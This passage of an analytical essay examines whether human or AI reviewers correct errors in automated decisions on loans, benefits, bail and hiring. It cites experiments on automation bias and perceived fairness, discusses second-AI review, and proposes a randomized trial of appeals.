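| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
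| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Wrong chatbot suggestions cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions, which most of their colleagues could answer unaided. But on hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly, because they rejected many of its suggestions. Telling caseworkers to trust the chatbot more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so they needed a way to tell which suggestions were wrong.

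In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants picked white and non-white men at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that with a biased system, they picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single recommendation was clearly a mistake. The bias was visible only across many choices, so someone reviewing one case at a time may never notice it.

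Small inconveniences also affect whether reviewers correct errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

### Approving every output and answering an objection

The people in these studies were helping to make a first decision or checking output that nobody had disputed. A right to contest, by contrast, requires a reviewer to reconsider a case because someone has said what is wrong with the decision.

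| | Approving outputs in advance | Reconsidering after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases | All of them | Those that someone disputes |
| What the reviewer has | Usually the file the system used | The file, the objection and any new evidence |
| What she looks for | Any error | The error alleged |

A reviewer who would do more harm than good by checking every decision can still be useful if she checks only the contested ones. The lender in the earlier example refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them because of a false debt, and receives 140 objections, 50 of them correct. Its reviewer corrects 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 10% of right ones. If she reviews only the 140 objections, she corrects 40 decisions and wrongly reverses nine. If she reviews all 1,000 refusals, she corrects 80 and wrongly reverses 90, so the lender would make fewer errors without her. Her error rates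 are the same in both cases, but reviewing every refusal gives her far more correct decisions to reverse by mistake.

The example probably understates the difference, because it assumes the officer is no better at finding an error when someone has pointed to it. She can easily miss a paid-off car loan when skimming 1,000 files, but with Holm's closing statement in hand, she only has to compare two numbers. This advantage is smaller when the objection calls for judgement.

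None of the field studies and experiments above tested how reviewers reconsider a decision after a specific objection, so the sceptics have much less evidence about appeals than about routine oversight. Supporters of appeals also have little direct evidence, because overturn rates alone do not show whether the reviewers were right. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that researchers have paid far less attention to contestation than to recourse. Stewart similarly finds that researchers concentrate on why a decision was reached and neglect forums and remedies.

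Having a person approve decisions in advance can make them harder to challenge later. Huang and Grote note that when a human has the final say, the applicant also has to understand how that human used the model's recommendation. If a loan officer refuses Holm after seeing her score, correcting the score may not be enough, because the officer can cite other reasons for the refusal.

Reconsideration can also turn back into routine approval. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have a language model draft rulings in disputed unemployment cases from hearing transcripts and evidence, which aimed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft if she agreed with it. Although the claimant has objected and had a hearing, the referee starts from a finished draft, much like an officer who signs off refusals. Her mistakes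 could be hard to undo, because a court that hears the case later cannot substitute its judgement for hers.

### Perceived fairness

Human review can make a system look fairer even if the reviewer corrects nothing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Adding the human reviewer closed this gap overall, but only partly among Black liberals.

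The researchers also varied how much work the reviewer did. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026), the notice of a talk on the study, reports that even a brief review closed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

The participants judged a procedure, not the accuracy of its results. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 bail decisions wrong. In one court, a judge studies each file and corrects 60 of them. In another, a judge glances at each file and corrects five. If neither judge adds mistakes, 40 wrong decisions remain in the first court and 95 in the second. The experiments suggest that the public might consider the two courts about equally fair.

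Job seekers also value a human for reasons other than accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 Americans to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of selection by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. Offering human re-review after a rejection added 16 points, and this effect did not grow as the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly value procedure for its own sake, which fits the dignity argument. But it also means an employer could win about as much approval by adding a human decision-maker as by preventing most wrongful rejections. Participants were not told how well the re-review worked, so they may have assumed that it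 did.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is most likely to help when she has information that the system lacked. The best bail judges and the child-protection teams both used such information, and an objection is an easy way to supply it. She should read the objection herself. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that Pasquale discusses, a minister had relied on a summary of people's representations about a sacred site. The judges held that he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view of them. The reviewer could also write down what the letter and documents show before she sees the system's answer, since research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* finds that people who decide first are less likely to rely on AI uncritically.

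The human reviewer must have the authority to change the result, as the legal tests of human involvement already require. She must also have a way to pass on complaints about the rule itself.

It is easy to promise reviewers time and later cut it. A Nevada referee who spent five minutes on each ruling could sign 84 in a seven-hour day, but she could hardly read the transcripts. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases, as Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports.

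Disagreeing with the system should bring a reviewer no more work or blame than agreeing does. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had made the same one. A reviewer who reverses a refusal loses that protection. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who disagrees with the system's draft has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could reveal faults in the model, but a busy referee might sign a doubtful draft to avoid it. The department could remove this incentive by requiring reasons for every ruling and investigating a random sample of agreements as well.

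The organisation also needs to record each reversal, the ground for it and the reviewer's name. It can use this record to find other files with the same error. It can also use it to identify which reviewers are good at the job, if someone independent rechecks a sample of both the decisions they reversed and those they upheld. Without that check, a reviewer who reverses nothing and one who reverses everything could both look diligent.

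### Review by a second AI system

An AI reviewer would never run short of time or fear a supervisor, and it would cost far less than a person. It may, however, share the first system's errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had a second model recheck 40 decisions. The second model agreed with all 40, but the paper declines to call this verification because two models can make the same mistake. The sample was also small. If the models really disagreed at a rate r, the chance of 40 agreements in a row would be

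(1 − r)⁴⁰,

which is still about 5% when r is 7%. So 40 agreements cannot rule out disagreement in up to about 7% of cases.

A second model would refuse Holm again if it saw only the same false debt, so it must also receive her closing statement. The second model should probably come from a different developer, too. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumés they wrote. In simulations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A model might likewise favor its own written refusal over an applicant's letter, although Xu did not test appeals.

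Models also make many mistakes on benefit rules. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of questions about food benefits, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scores about 77%. The caseworkers in the chatbot experiment scored 49% unaided, but they answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. An AI reviewer might do better than an overworked person and still get almost one answer in four wrong.

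Whether that is acceptable depends on why people should have a right to contest:

| Argument for the right | Would review by a second AI system satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, if it corrects more decisions than it spoils |
| A hearing before the loss | Partly; it is fast, but a claimant may have nobody to question |
| Acting for oneself | Partly; she can make her case and get an answer, but a program cannot take responsibility for an unfair rule |
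| Dignity | No, if Susienka is right that an AI system cannot bear the moral weight of a decision |

For a van loan, accuracy and speed matter most. Wang and colleagues cite research in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A lender could therefore let an AI system check recorded facts and look for misapplied rules within minutes. A person could then review all other challenges, along with any applicant the system refuses again. In the EU, Article 22 would require the lender to offer human intervention anyway.

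The AI system could also check refusals that nobody contests. It should flag suspected errors for a person to review rather than reverse those refusals itself, since most of them may be correct.

### A trial of reconsideration

A large American health insurer could test whether reviewers correct errors after an objection. Researchers could take 5,000 appeals that are not urgent and assign them at random to four groups of 1,250:

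- a human reviewer sees the file and the original refusal, but not the patient's objection
- a human reviewer also sees the objection and any new evidence
- a human reviewer sees the file, the objection and the evidence, and writes down her conclusion before she sees the refusal
- a second AI system sees the file, the refusal, the objection and the evidence

An independent panel of doctors would then investigate every case in full, without knowing which group it was in or what the reviewer had decided. The panel's finding would take effect whenever it favoured the patient, so nobody would lose treatment because a reviewer had not seen her objection. For each group, the researchers would count how many wrong refusals the reviewers corrected and how many correct refusals they reversed. With 1,250 cases in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct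 outcomes from 70% to 75%.

If human reviewers who saw the objection got no more cases right than those who did not, Huq would have a strong argument for spending the money on audits instead. If they corrected many more mistaken refusals and wrongly reversed few decisions, the poor record of bail judges would be a bad guide to how well appeals work. Results from the AI group would show whether accuracy requires a human reviewer, but not whether dignity does.

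The same trial could also test whether reviewers dismiss objections for being emotional. In the two groups where human reviewers see the objection, half the reviewers would receive the patient's own letter and half a plain list of the claims in it, with the same documents attached. The panel would already have established which patients were right. If more of those patients won when the reviewer saw only the list, something in the letters was making reviewers more likely to deny them treatment. The researchers could then compare the angry letters with the calm ones to see whether anger was the reason.
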